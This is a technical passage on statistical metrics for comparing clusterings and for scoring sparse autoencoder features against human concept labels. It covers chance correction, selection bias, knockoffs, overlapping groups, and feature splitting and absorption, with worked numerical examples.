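Randomly splitting the cluster of five animals and bacon into two clusters of three always puts three animals in one and two animals and bacon in the other. The uncertainty about category among these six words drops from 0.65 bits to 0.46, because three of them are now in a pure cluster. Mutual information for the whole table rises from 0.864 to 0.959 bits, although the split ignored the categories. Neither mutual information nor purity can fall after a split, and here purity stays at 0.83.

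NMI falls slightly here, from 0.59 to 0.56, because the split also raises the entropy of the clusters, which is part of the denominator. ARI falls much further, from 0.45 to 0.28. Normalization therefore offsets some of the advantage of small clusters, but not all of it, as the table of random clusterings shows.

For a random clustering with $c$ clusters and $r$ categories, the expected mutual information is roughly

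$$E[I] \approx \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With 500 items and 10 equal categories, this corresponds to an NMI of about 0.006 for two random clusters and 0.07 for 22. The excess shrinks as the number of items grows, so it matters most when clusters are small. Bailey (2015), in *Statistically Correcting for Chance using the Adjusted and Standardized Mutual Information Measures*, shows that subtracting this approximation is not an effective correction in general. For the three clusters in the twelve-word example, the approximation gives 0.24 bits, while AMI subtracts the exact value of 0.32 bits.

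Lim ran a larger version of this test, with 1,024 objects in 32 equal categories and random clusterings of up to 1,024 clusters. NMI rose with the number of clusters, reaching $5/7.5$, or 0.67, with one object per cluster, while AMI and ARI stayed near 0. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* derives the bias mathematically and finds it especially pronounced when an algorithm detects more groups than exist. According to the documentation for *normalized_mutual_info_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the score is not adjusted for chance, and AMI is a possible alternative.

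This bias can affect comparisons of SAE features. If a researcher assigns each token to its most active feature, the dictionary size sets the maximum number of clusters, so NMI will tend to be higher for the larger dictionary.

### Selection bias

AMI gives random clusterings an average of 0 whatever their number of clusters, but it can still favor finer clusterings when several candidates are compared and the highest score wins. In *Standardized Mutual Information for Clustering Comparisons*, Romano, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared a reference of 500 records in 10 equal clusters with six random candidates, which had 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 clusters. They repeated this 5,000 times and recorded which candidate scored highest. An unbiased measure would rank each one highest 16.7% of the time. Under plain mutual information, the candidate with 22 clusters won more than 90% of the time.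 Under AMI it won 24% of the time, and the candidate with two clusters won 8%.

The reason is that AMI corrects the average but not the spread. By a standard large-sample approximation, the AMI of a random clustering in this experiment has a standard deviation of about 0.003 with two clusters and 0.008 with 22. Both average 0, but the more variable score is more likely to be the highest of six. (It is also more likely to be the lowest, which nobody reports.)

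Having fewer records has the same effect. In another experiment, Romano and colleagues compared random clusterings that covered 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 of the same 100 points. The clustering with 20 points scored highest far more often than the one with 100, under both mutual information and AMI. So if one layer has labels for 20 words and another for 100, the layer with fewer labels is more likely to score highest by chance.

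These differences are small in absolute terms. The highest-scoring candidate in the 500-record comparison would typically have an AMI of about 0.01, so selection bias can't explain why one candidate has an AMI of 0.5 and another has 0.4 on that many records. Selection bias becomes a concern with small samples, many candidates or weak agreement.

### Standardized scores and p-values

Romano and colleagues correct for the spread by dividing by it:

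$$\text{SMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(I)}}$$

Standardized mutual information (SMI) is the number of standard deviations by which the observed mutual information exceeds its average under shuffling. In the 500-record experiment, each of the six candidates had the highest SMI about equally often. Romano and colleagues recommend SMI when more than three clusterings are being compared and the contingency table averages fewer than five records per cell. The table for 10 categories and 22 clusters averages 2.3 records per cell.

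The SMI measures evidence against chance, which is not the same as agreement. Romano and colleagues give the example of 100 records in two equal categories, where a clustering with two equal clusters places 47 of each 50 records correctly. The AMI is 0.67 and the SMI is 64. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the AMI would still be about 0.67, but the SMI would be around 660.

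SMI can even be higher for a worse clustering. Suppose 500 items belong to 10 equal categories. By the large-sample approximation, a perfect clustering scores about 175 standard deviations above chance, while one that merges the categories in pairs, leaving five clusters, scores about 185. AMI ranks them correctly, at 1 for the perfect clustering and 0.83 for the merged one. Klede, Altstidl and colleagues (2023), in *p-value Adjustment for Monotonous, Unbiased, and Fast Clustering Comparison*, describe SMI's failure to rise with better agreement as a major drawback.

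They instead propose a p-value, defined here as the share of random shuffles that score lower than the real clustering, with ties counting half. They prove that this removes selection bias, which they call type II bias, and show that the bias affects both the ARI and the AMI. For the Rand index, they also prove that the p-value always rises when a clustering improves by splitting a cluster along category lines or merging two clusters from the same category.

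Both remedies take more computation. The time to compute SMI exactly grows with the cube of the number of records, and Romano and colleagues needed 11 seconds for a single 4×4 table of 350 records. Klede and colleagues found a much faster formula for the standardized Rand index, with a running time that depends only on the number of cells in the table. An exact p-value is infeasible to compute even for small datasets, so they estimate it from random tables.

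The p-value is also poor at distinguishing between good clusterings. With 1,000 shuffles, the perfect clustering and the one with merged pairs would both score 1, because no shuffle would come close to either. The p-value is useful for testing whether a clustering beats chance or for choosing among weak candidates, but the AMI or ARI is more informative for comparing good ones.

### Counting the cost of the contingency table

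Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace NMI's preference for many clusters to an omission in the usual formula. They treat mutual information as a saving in message length. Suppose a sender tells a receiver which category each of the twelve words belongs to, and both already know the category sizes. There are 13,860 possible assignments, so the message takes $\log_2 13{,}860$, or 13.8 bits. If the receiver also knows the clusters and the contingency table, fewer assignments remain and the message is shorter.

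| Bits needed | Two words misplaced | Twelve one-word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, without the clusters | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Categories, given clusters and contingency table | 4.6 | 0 |
| Apparent saving | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Contingency table | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| Net saving | 3.4 | 0 |

The usual mutual information is a large-sample approximation to the apparent reduction in message length per word. It leaves out the bits needed to send the contingency table. When each cluster contains one word, the table is a list of every word's category, so sending it takes as many bits as sending the original message. *Reduced* mutual information subtracts the bits needed for the table.

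The figures above use the simplest version, which treats every table with the right totals as equally likely. The clustering with two mistakes has 54 such tables, so specifying one takes 5.8 bits. Even a perfect clustering loses 5.8 of its 13.8 bits under this version. Jerdee and colleagues use a more efficient code, which gives short descriptions to tables whose counts are concentrated in a few cells, as they are when a clustering is good. *Comment on "Improved mutual information measure for clustering, classification, and community detection"* (2020) had criticised the earlier version, disputing both its performance and the examples used to motivate it.

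AMI fits the same framework, because the expected information it subtracts equals the average amount of information needed to send the table for randomly shuffled labels. Jerdee and colleagues object that shuffling mostly produces tables with evenly spread counts, unlike the tables researchers get in practice.

Jerdee and colleagues also criticize dividing by the average of the two entropies in NMI, because a candidate's score then depends on its own entropy, which can reverse a ranking. For example, the random cut through the animals raised mutual information but lowered NMI. They instead divide by the value the ground truth gets when compared with itself, which is the same for every candidate. They show that no other normalization both gives a perfect match a score of 1 and always preserves the ranking by the unnormalized measure.

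With ordinary mutual information, this asymmetric score is Rosenberg and Hirschberg's homogeneity, which is 1 for the twelve one-word clusters. The new denominator is therefore safe only with the correction for the table. Jerdee and colleagues acknowledge that the usual denominator partly corrects for excess clusters, though by accident.

They tested six measures on community detection, the task of dividing a network into densely connected groups. They ran six algorithms on artificial networks with known groups and between 200 and 51,200 nodes. The share of connections that ran between groups varied from about 0.2 to 0.8. When the network was large and its groups were distinct, an algorithm called InfoMap scored highest on every measure. For weaker groups, the best candidates were two settings of another algorithm, one of which produced far more groups than the other. Standard NMI was usually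 higher for the setting with many groups, even where that setting greatly overestimated their number. The asymmetric reduced measure was usually higher for the other setting. When the groups were so faint that most measures gave every algorithm a negative score, NMI still gave the setting with many groups a positive score.

AMI and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar results in these tests, so most of the practical benefit seems to come from replacing NMI with either one. Jerdee and colleagues provide a Python package for their measure. Amelio and Pizzuti (2016), in *Correction for Closeness*, instead scale NMI down when the number of groups is wrong.

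Corrections can also be too strong. Lim divided a network of 217 office workers from 12 departments into varying numbers of communities. Agreement with the departments peaked at 17 communities by NMI, at 10 by AMI and ARI, and at 4 by the earlier reduced measure, which Lim considers too conservative. This is only one network, but it shows that the index can strongly influence the chosen number of clusters. Researchers also face this choice when they cluster a language model's representations of words.

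### The best of many random features

For a dictionary, the search happens across features. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a concept, and a feature fires on 50 images at random. The feature and the concept share 2.5 images on average, so the expected F1 is $2.5/50$, or 0.05. But coverage and similar metrics keep only the best feature for each concept. If $X$ is the number of shared images for one random feature, the expected overlap of the best of $m$ independent features is

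$$E[\max] = \sum_{k \ge 1} \left(1 - \left(1 - P(X \ge k)\right)^m\right)$$

Dividing this by 50 gives the expected best F1. The table also includes smaller and larger samples in which the concept and the features each still cover 5% of the images.

| Number of random features | Best F1, 100 images | Best F1, 1,000 images | Best F1, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
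| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 32,768 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

On 1,000 images, the best of 4,096 meaningless features has an F1 of 0.18. The usual correction for chance lowers this only to 0.14, because it uses the expected F1 of a single feature chosen in advance, which is 0.05.

The number of labelled images matters more than the number of features. With 100 images, only five show the concept, and at least one of 4,096 random features usually fires on three of them. Its F1 of 0.59 would make it look like a respectable detector. With 10,000 images, the best F1 among even 32,768 random features averages only about 0.09. The problem comes from having few positive examples, so it can also affect a rare concept in a large dataset.

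Chance matches mainly affect concepts that have no real detector. If a feature detects a concept with an F1 of 0.80, unrelated features that reach 0.18 by chance don't change the maximum. Suppose two dictionaries, one with 128 features and one with 4,096, each have such detectors for half the concepts on a list and only unrelated features for the other half. On 1,000 images, coverage would be 0.47 for the smaller dictionary and 0.49 for the larger. On 100 images, it would be 0.60 and 0.69, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

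Not all of the improvement from a larger dictionary is luck, because more features can also include genuine detectors for more concepts. Features in a real dictionary are also not independent, so 4,096 of them may offer fewer distinct chances of a lucky match than the calculation assumes. An untrained SAE of the same size is a more realistic baseline than independent random features.

### Choosing the layer and the cut-off

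Every other choice a researcher makes by looking at the score also enlarges the search. If a model has 12 layers and each has a dictionary of 4,096 features, reporting the best layer for each concept means taking the maximum over 49,152 features. In the example with 1,000 images, that raises the expected best F1 from 0.18 to 0.21 when all the features are random.

Cut-offs work similarly, although the results at different cut-offs are not independent, since a higher cut-off keeps a subset of the same firings. Searching over cut-offs can also raise the score because chance F1 depends on the firing rate. Suppose a random feature activates at least slightly on every image. At a cut-off where it fires on 50 of the 1,000 images, its expected F1 is 0.05. At a cut-off of zero, it fires on all of them and its F1 is 0.095. Keeping the better of the two therefore guarantees an uninformative feature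 a score of at least 0.095.

### Selecting on one sample and scoring on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature, layer and cut-off on one part of the data and compute the reported score on the rest. Suppose a researcher splits the 1,000 images into halves with 25 positive examples each. The best of 4,096 random features would have an F1 of about 0.25 on the first half, because chance raises the best score more in a smaller sample. Its expected F1 on the second half would be only 0.05, while a real detector would score about the same on both halves.

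Karvonen and colleagues used such a split for their reconstructed game boards. Their coverage formula doesn't include one, but it is easy to add. For text, each document should go entirely on one side of the split, because otherwise a feature that happens to match the topic of one long document could score well on both sides.

For clusterings, one can likewise choose the number of clusters on half of the words and report agreement on the other half. The index still has to correct for chance, because a clustering with many small clusters would have an inflated NMI on new words too. Held-out scoring prevents luck in the selection from raising the reported score, but a candidate can still be selected because of luck.

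### Correcting for the number of comparisons

When there are too few positive examples to split, a researcher can test whether the best match is better than a search through random features would produce. In the example with 1,000 images, one random feature has a 3.4% chance of sharing six or more images with the concept, so an F1 of 0.12 would be significant at the usual 5% level. But about 138 of 4,096 random features would pass that test.

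The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, a match needs at least 12 shared images, or an F1 of 0.24. If the researcher tests those features against 100 concepts, a match needs at least 14 shared images, or an F1 of 0.28. The threshold rises slowly because each additional shared image makes a chance match several times less likely. Strong detectors pass easily, so the correction has little effect on whether a dictionary is found to have good detectors. A feature that barely passes can be distinguished from chance but is still a poor detector.

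The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap or when several cut-offs use the same firings. Repeating the entire search on shuffled labels accounts for the dependence between these tests, as long as the shuffle preserves the structure of the data.

A researcher who wants a list of promising features may accept a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false entries among the features selected. Controlling it at 10% allows about 10 false entries in a list of 100, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one.

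### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with a method called knockoffs. For every real feature, one generates an artificial partner with the same average and the same correlations with the other features. The partner carries no information about the label beyond what the real features already contain. A classifier then receives all the real and artificial features together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that it gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of the partner, the statistic is

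$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useful feature should get more weight than its partner, so $W_j$ should be large and positive. For a useless feature, the two are interchangeable and $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

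$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The labels marked 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Because the method needs more sentences than features, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25.2%) passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower.

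Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the tested features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail the test when the sample is too small to show its effect or when another feature carries the same information. If two features fire on exactly the same sentences, neither adds information beyond the other, and the method may reject both.

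The reported signs also suggest that more than 129 features are informative. $W_j$ was positive for 332 of the 512 features and negative or zero for the other 180. Useless features should be split evenly between positive and negative, so the informative ones should account for the excess of at least 152 positive values, give or take about 20. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative values as actively misleading, but ordinary useless features should also produce some negative values under this method.

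The guarantee covers only the expected share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it doesn't mean that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false. It also requires knowing the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for SAE features because they are never negative and often exactly zero. Running the same procedure on shuffled sentiment labels would be a useful check, because it should then select almost nothing.

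Selection by knockoffs is a narrower test of a feature than an agreement metric is. One of the strongest features in the study was active on 74% of the sentences and another on only 5%, but selection doesn't measure the precision or recall of either as a detector of positive reviews. A researcher who wants to name the selected features would still need to score them, preferably on sentences not used to select them.

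## What if features overlap, or are finer or coarser than the labels?

Suppose people label four words as animals (dog, cat, salmon, tuna) and four as foods (salmon, tuna, bread, rice). An SAE has one feature that fires on exactly the animals and another that fires on exactly the foods. Each feature has an F1 of 1 for its matching label, but neither the features nor the labels partition the six words, because salmon and tuna belong to both groups. Network researchers call such a set of groups a cover.

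Features in real dictionaries overlap much more than this. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, most of the SAEs keep about 32 features active per image, which matches the average number of attributes people marked on each bird photograph. Assigning each image only to its strongest feature discards the other 31 or so.

In the six-word example, suppose salmon and tuna activate the animal feature more strongly than the food feature. Assigning each word to its strongest feature then gives the clusters {dog, cat, salmon, tuna} and {bread, rice}. The food feature seems to have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although the feature hasn't changed.

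### Indices for overlapping groups

The omega index, which Collins and Dent proposed in 1988, extends the ARI to covers. For every pair of items, it counts the groups that the two items share in each cover, and the covers agree on the pair only if the counts are equal. The six words make 15 pairs. By the human labels, salmon and tuna share two groups, ten pairs share one, and four share none. In the forced partition, seven pairs share one cluster and eight share none. The two agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, and chance agreement follows from the counts:

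$$\omega_{\text{exp}} = \frac{4 \times 8 + 10 \times 7 + 1 \times 0}{15^2} = 0.45 \qquad \Omega = \frac{0.67 - 0.45}{1 - 0.45} = 0.39$$

When groups don't overlap, omega equals the ARI. DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge (2026), in *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers*, call omega "quite harsh" because it gives no partial credit. Salmon and tuna share one cluster but two labels, so omega counts the pair as a complete disagreement, just as if they shared no cluster. *Accuracy Evaluation of Overlapping and Multi-resolution Clustering Algorithms on Large Datasets* (2019) proposes a softer version that divides the smaller count by the larger, which would give this pair half credit.

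Overlapping NMI treats each group as a yes-or-no variable. For each group in one cover, it finds the group in the other cover that leaves the least uncertainty about membership, ignoring groups that are closer to being its opposite. The sum of these remaining uncertainties is $H(K\mid C)$ for the features and $H(C\mid K)$ for the labels. The original 2009 version is 1 minus the average *share* of uncertainty that remains in the two directions. McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011), in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms*, found a serious flaw in this version. If there are 20 true groups of ten items each and an algorithm finds only one, no uncertainty remains about the group it found, so that direction contributes 0.5 and the total score is 0.525. A cover that contains every possible group has the same problem in the other direction, because each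 true group has a perfect match. A dictionary that detected only one concept out of 20, or one so large that it matched every concept, could therefore score about 0.5.

McDaid and colleagues instead divide the shared information by the larger entropy:

$$\text{NMI}_{\max} = \frac{\tfrac12\left[H(K) - H(K\mid C) + H(C) - H(C\mid K)\right]}{\max\{H(K),\,H(C)\}}$$

This gives 0.05 when the algorithm finds one of the 20 groups, and the score rises linearly to 1 as it finds the rest. The flaw also appears in real data. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (Pizzorno, 2026) found that the original version gave 0.50 to a single group containing every page in a Wikipedia network, but only 0.017 to a cover an algorithm detected. The corrected version gave the single group 0.

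Extended BCubed computes precision and recall for each item, then averages each over all items. The precision for "salmon" is an average over every word that shares a cluster with it, including "salmon" itself. The value for each of these words is the number of clusters or the number of labels it shares with "salmon", whichever is smaller, divided by the number of shared clusters. Recall is the same calculation over words that share a label, divided by the number of shared labels. The forced partition has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F-score of 0.80.

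Rosales-Méndez and Ramírez-Cruz (2013), in *CICE-BCubed*, give an example with six items in six overlapping groups where a wrong answer gets a perfect score. Swapping items 2 and 3 everywhere produces different groups, but any two items still share as many groups as before. Extended BCubed is therefore 1, and omega would be 1 too, since it uses the same counts. To fix this, they multiply the credit for each pair by the IoU between the groups that contain the pair and those groups' best matches. Such coincidences seem unlikely with thousands of tokens, though.

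The table below compares these indices and best-match F1 on the six words. Best-match F1 averages the best F1 of each label and of each feature. The original two features score 1 on all four.

| Index | Forced partition | Average after shuffling the words | Original features plus a "fish" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0.39 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Overlapping NMI (corrected version) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
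| Extended BCubed, F-score | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Best-match F1, both directions | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Only omega corrects for chance. A BCubed score of 0.80 sounds good, but randomly chosen clusters of the same sizes average 0.65.

The last column adds a feature that fires only on salmon and tuna. It is a good fish detector, but the label list has no "fish", so every index falls. This is a problem for scoring SAEs, which can have thousands of features for concepts that nobody put on the list. Pizzorno similarly warns that, in networks, a poor score against categories taken from metadata is not evidence against the method.

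All these indices come from research on networks and clustering. Karvonen and colleagues' coverage metric and the matching scores in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* are instead based only on the features that match each label, so they don't penalize a dictionary for features that match no label, such as its fish detector.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

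Features can also be finer than the labels. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of one concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Both features are easy to name, but neither detects every token that starts with the letter.

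Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to track a concept but doesn't fire on some examples, where a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trace it to the penalty that keeps SAE features sparse. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both on that word. It can get the same reconstruction by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. If the two directions are at right angles and each is present with strength 1, separate features add 2 to the sum of activations, while one merged feature adds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

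They tested this on artificial data with four known features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE's detector for the common feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The detector would therefore have a recall of 20/25, or 0.80, and a precision of 1.

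For their main experiments, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded its activations at the word in question. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter directly from these activations. No SAE feature matched the probe's performance. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

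One feature had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" but did not fire on "short". A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off the second feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed information.

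To detect splitting, *A is for Absorption* trains a probe on the best $k$ features for a letter and then on the best $k+1$. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, the extra feature counts as part of a split. The candidates for absorption are tokens where the full probe gets the letter right but none of these features fires. A candidate counts as absorbed if switching off one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling, and that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the full probe classifies correctly. This rate was higher for larger and sparser SAEs, and every SAE tested had some absorption.

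Chanin and colleagues think this rate is too low, because it misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features absorb the concept together. The rate also depends on the layer, since after layer 17 the model has already moved the letter information to a later token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the switching-off step with a measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, which also captures partial absorption. The paper extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

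Features can also have low recall on concepts that lack a convenient probe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor imitations don't explain the result. Average recall on the new texts was lower in larger SAEs. The test doesn't identify the cause, but absorption is one possibility.

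### What splitting and absorption do to the scores

Suppose 100 of 200 tokens start with L. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 of the best single feature. For homogeneity and completeness, each token that starts with L belongs to the cluster of the feature that fires on it, and the other 100 tokens form one cluster.

| Features for "starts with L" | Precision | Recall | F1 | Homogeneity | Completeness |
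|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for all 100 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split: 70 lowercase, 30 uppercase | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Absorption: 80 in a general feature, 2 in each of ten word features | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Split into ten equal features | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.38 |

Precision and homogeneity are perfect in every row, so neither can be used to detect splitting or absorption. Recall and completeness both fall, but they can rank the cases differently. Absorption has a higher F1 than the two-way split because the general feature still covers 80 tokens, but its completeness is lower because the other 20 are scattered over ten clusters.

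The 0.03 threshold also treats these cases differently. Adding the uppercase feature to the lowercase one raises F1 from 0.82 to 1, which clearly counts as a split. Adding one word feature to the general feature raises F1 only from 0.89 to 0.90, so the word feature doesn't count as part of a split, and its tokens can count as absorbed. But a feature for a word that made up 10% of the L tokens would pass the threshold and count as a split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold and also requires an F1 above 0.4 for a feature to count as representing a letter.

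### Three ways to match features with concepts

Strict one-to-one assignment lets each feature count for at most one concept and picks the pairing with the highest total score. The dictionary whose only feature is "pets" had a coverage of 0.74 on the list dog, cat, pet and animal, but strict assignment would give it 0.25. This method also denies credit when a feature legitimately serves several labels. For example, a feature for yellow may be relevant to "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

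Best match per concept lets several concepts share a feature, although some papers call this one-to-one matching too. Like strict assignment, it gives a split concept only the F1 of its best part. Matching from concepts to features measures whether the dictionary has a detector for each concept, while matching from features to concepts measures whether each feature corresponds to a listed concept. DeWolfe and colleagues suggest that a score in one direction can be enough when complete coverage doesn't matter.

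The remaining option is to match a concept with a group of features, which counts as firing whenever any member fires. This would raise the score for the two-way split in the table from 0.82 to 1. With at most three features in the group, the score for the absorption case would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91, because each word feature adds just two tokens.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Choosing the features with the highest individual scores can produce a coalition whose members all cover the same examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* introduces an algorithm called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) to avoid this. It keeps track of the residual, which is the set of labelled examples that the coalition doesn't cover yet. In each round it

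1. picks the feature that best matches the residual,
2. joins the feature's firings to those of the coalition with a logical OR,
3. removes the examples that the feature covers from the residual, and
4. stops if F1 against the full label has not risen, leaving out the last feature.

Suppose images 1 to 10 out of 20 show stripes, and there are four features:

| Feature | Fires on images | F1 for "striped" |
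|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6, 11 | 0.71 |
| B | 1–5 | 0.67 |
| C | 6–9 | 0.57 |
| D | 10, 12, 13 | 0.15 |

The two best individual features are A and B, but B adds nothing to A, so together they still have an F1 of 0.71. If FBMP uses F1 to pick features, it proceeds as follows:

| Round | Residual | Best feature | Coalition then fires on | F1 for "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | A | 1–6, 11 | 0.71 |
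| 2 | 7–10 | C | 1–9, 11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10 | D | 1–13 | 0.87 |

In round 3, D covers the last striped image but adds two false alarms. F1 falls, so the algorithm stops and returns A and C.

This procedure is greedy, so it may miss the best coalition. B and C together would have an F1 of 0.95, because they avoid A's false alarm on image 11. Adding a feature with OR can fill in missing examples but can't remove a false alarm. For this reason, the paper recommends picking features by $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, while keeping ordinary F1 for the stopping rule. B has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.83 and A has 0.79, so the algorithm starts with B, adds C, and stops at an F1 of 0.95.

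An OR also suits some kinds of splitting better than others. It works for lowercase and uppercase L, where each feature covers part of the concept. The paper's own motivating example is "striped belly", which may split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly region. Joining those with OR would include birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies. That concept needs an AND, which the algorithm cannot build. (The paper's formula for the average score does print the symbol for "and", but the algorithm itself uses "or".)

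A coalition with enough features can describe almost any label. Fifty features for individual words could together have a high F1 for "starts with S" even if the SAE had no general feature for it, and a larger dictionary makes a chance fit more likely. It therefore makes sense to limit the coalition's size and report it. When the paper allowed up to 20 features for each of 312 bird attributes, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. The paper suggests that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten, and uses a default limit of three.

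### The hierarchical ARI

For partitions, there is a simpler way to avoid penalizing fine clusters. The maximum in the ordinary ARI is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the numbers of pairs together in the clusters and in the categories. The variant that Lippitt and colleagues call hierarchical uses the smaller of the two instead:

$$\text{ARI}_{\text{h}} = \frac{T - PQ/M}{\min(P,Q) - PQ/M}$$

where, as before, $T$ is the number of pairs together in both partitions and $M$ is the number of all pairs. It reaches 1 exactly when one partition refines the other, meaning that each of its groups lies entirely inside a group of the other. In the twelve-word example, the clustering that only splits the animals therefore scores 1 instead of 0.66.

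Actual mistakes still lower the hierarchical ARI. The clustering that misplaced bacon and salmon scores 0.45 on both the ordinary and hierarchical ARI, because its clusters contain the same number of pairs as the categories. After the random split of its largest cluster, the ordinary ARI drops to 0.28, but the hierarchical ARI drops only to 0.42.

The index doesn't distinguish clusters that are too fine from clusters that are too coarse. Merging foods and colours into one cluster also scores 1. A single correct pair can be enough for that score, as when a clustering puts dog and cat together and leaves the other ten words on their own. A random pair of words would score 1 one time in three and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0. A hierarchical ARI near 1 is therefore hard to interpret without either the number and sizes of the clusters or the ordinary ARI.

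### Is a finer feature an error?

Chanin and colleagues say that splitting is "not necessarily problematic", because the resulting features are still easy to identify and, depending on the context, either one "L" feature or two may be more useful. The lowercase feature has an F1 of 0.82 for "starts with L", but would have an F1 of 1 for "starts with lowercase l". Here the score is low because the label list doesn't include "starts with lowercase l".

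Features can be coarser than the labels too. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, three of the four images that most activated the feature matched to "orange upperparts" lacked that label, because the birds were orange underneath. The feature seems to detect orange plumage reasonably well, but the labels divide orange plumage by body part.

Researchers can decide such cases by adding the missing label and scoring the feature again. If it scores well, it was a correct feature for a concept that nobody had listed. Researchers should choose the new label before looking at the test data, and it should be one that people would use anyway, because otherwise they could use this method to excuse any low score.

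Absorption is different because no natural label fits the general feature. A label for "short" would give the specific feature a good score, but the general feature would still need a name like "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". Anyone who used the general feature to find words starting with S would miss those exceptions without warning. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where such gaps could matter a lot. Low recall is a defect for that use, even if every feature has a sensible name. If the goal is to explore what a model represents, though, the finer features may be just as informative as the general one.

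## How closely do language models' word clusters match human categories?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest direct use of partition indices on language models. The researchers clustered the models' representations of everyday words and compared the clusters with categories from classic psychology experiments. They conclude that models broadly recover human categories but miss finer distinctions within them. The mean AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings (the fixed vector a model looks up for each token before processing context) and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an old and fairly small model, reached 0.60.

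### Three studies, clustered separately

The words come from three studies in which people rated how typical each item was of a category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

| Study | Items | Categories | Average items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1973 | 48 | 8 | 6 |
| Rosch, 1975 | 552 | 10 | 55 |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 449 | 18 | 25 |

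That makes 1,049 items in 36 categories, although Shani and colleagues give the total as 34 categories. For each study, they ran k-means with as many clusters as human categories, repeated this from 100 random starts, and averaged the scores. They then averaged over the three studies. The conference version of *From Tokens to Thoughts* covers more than 40 models.

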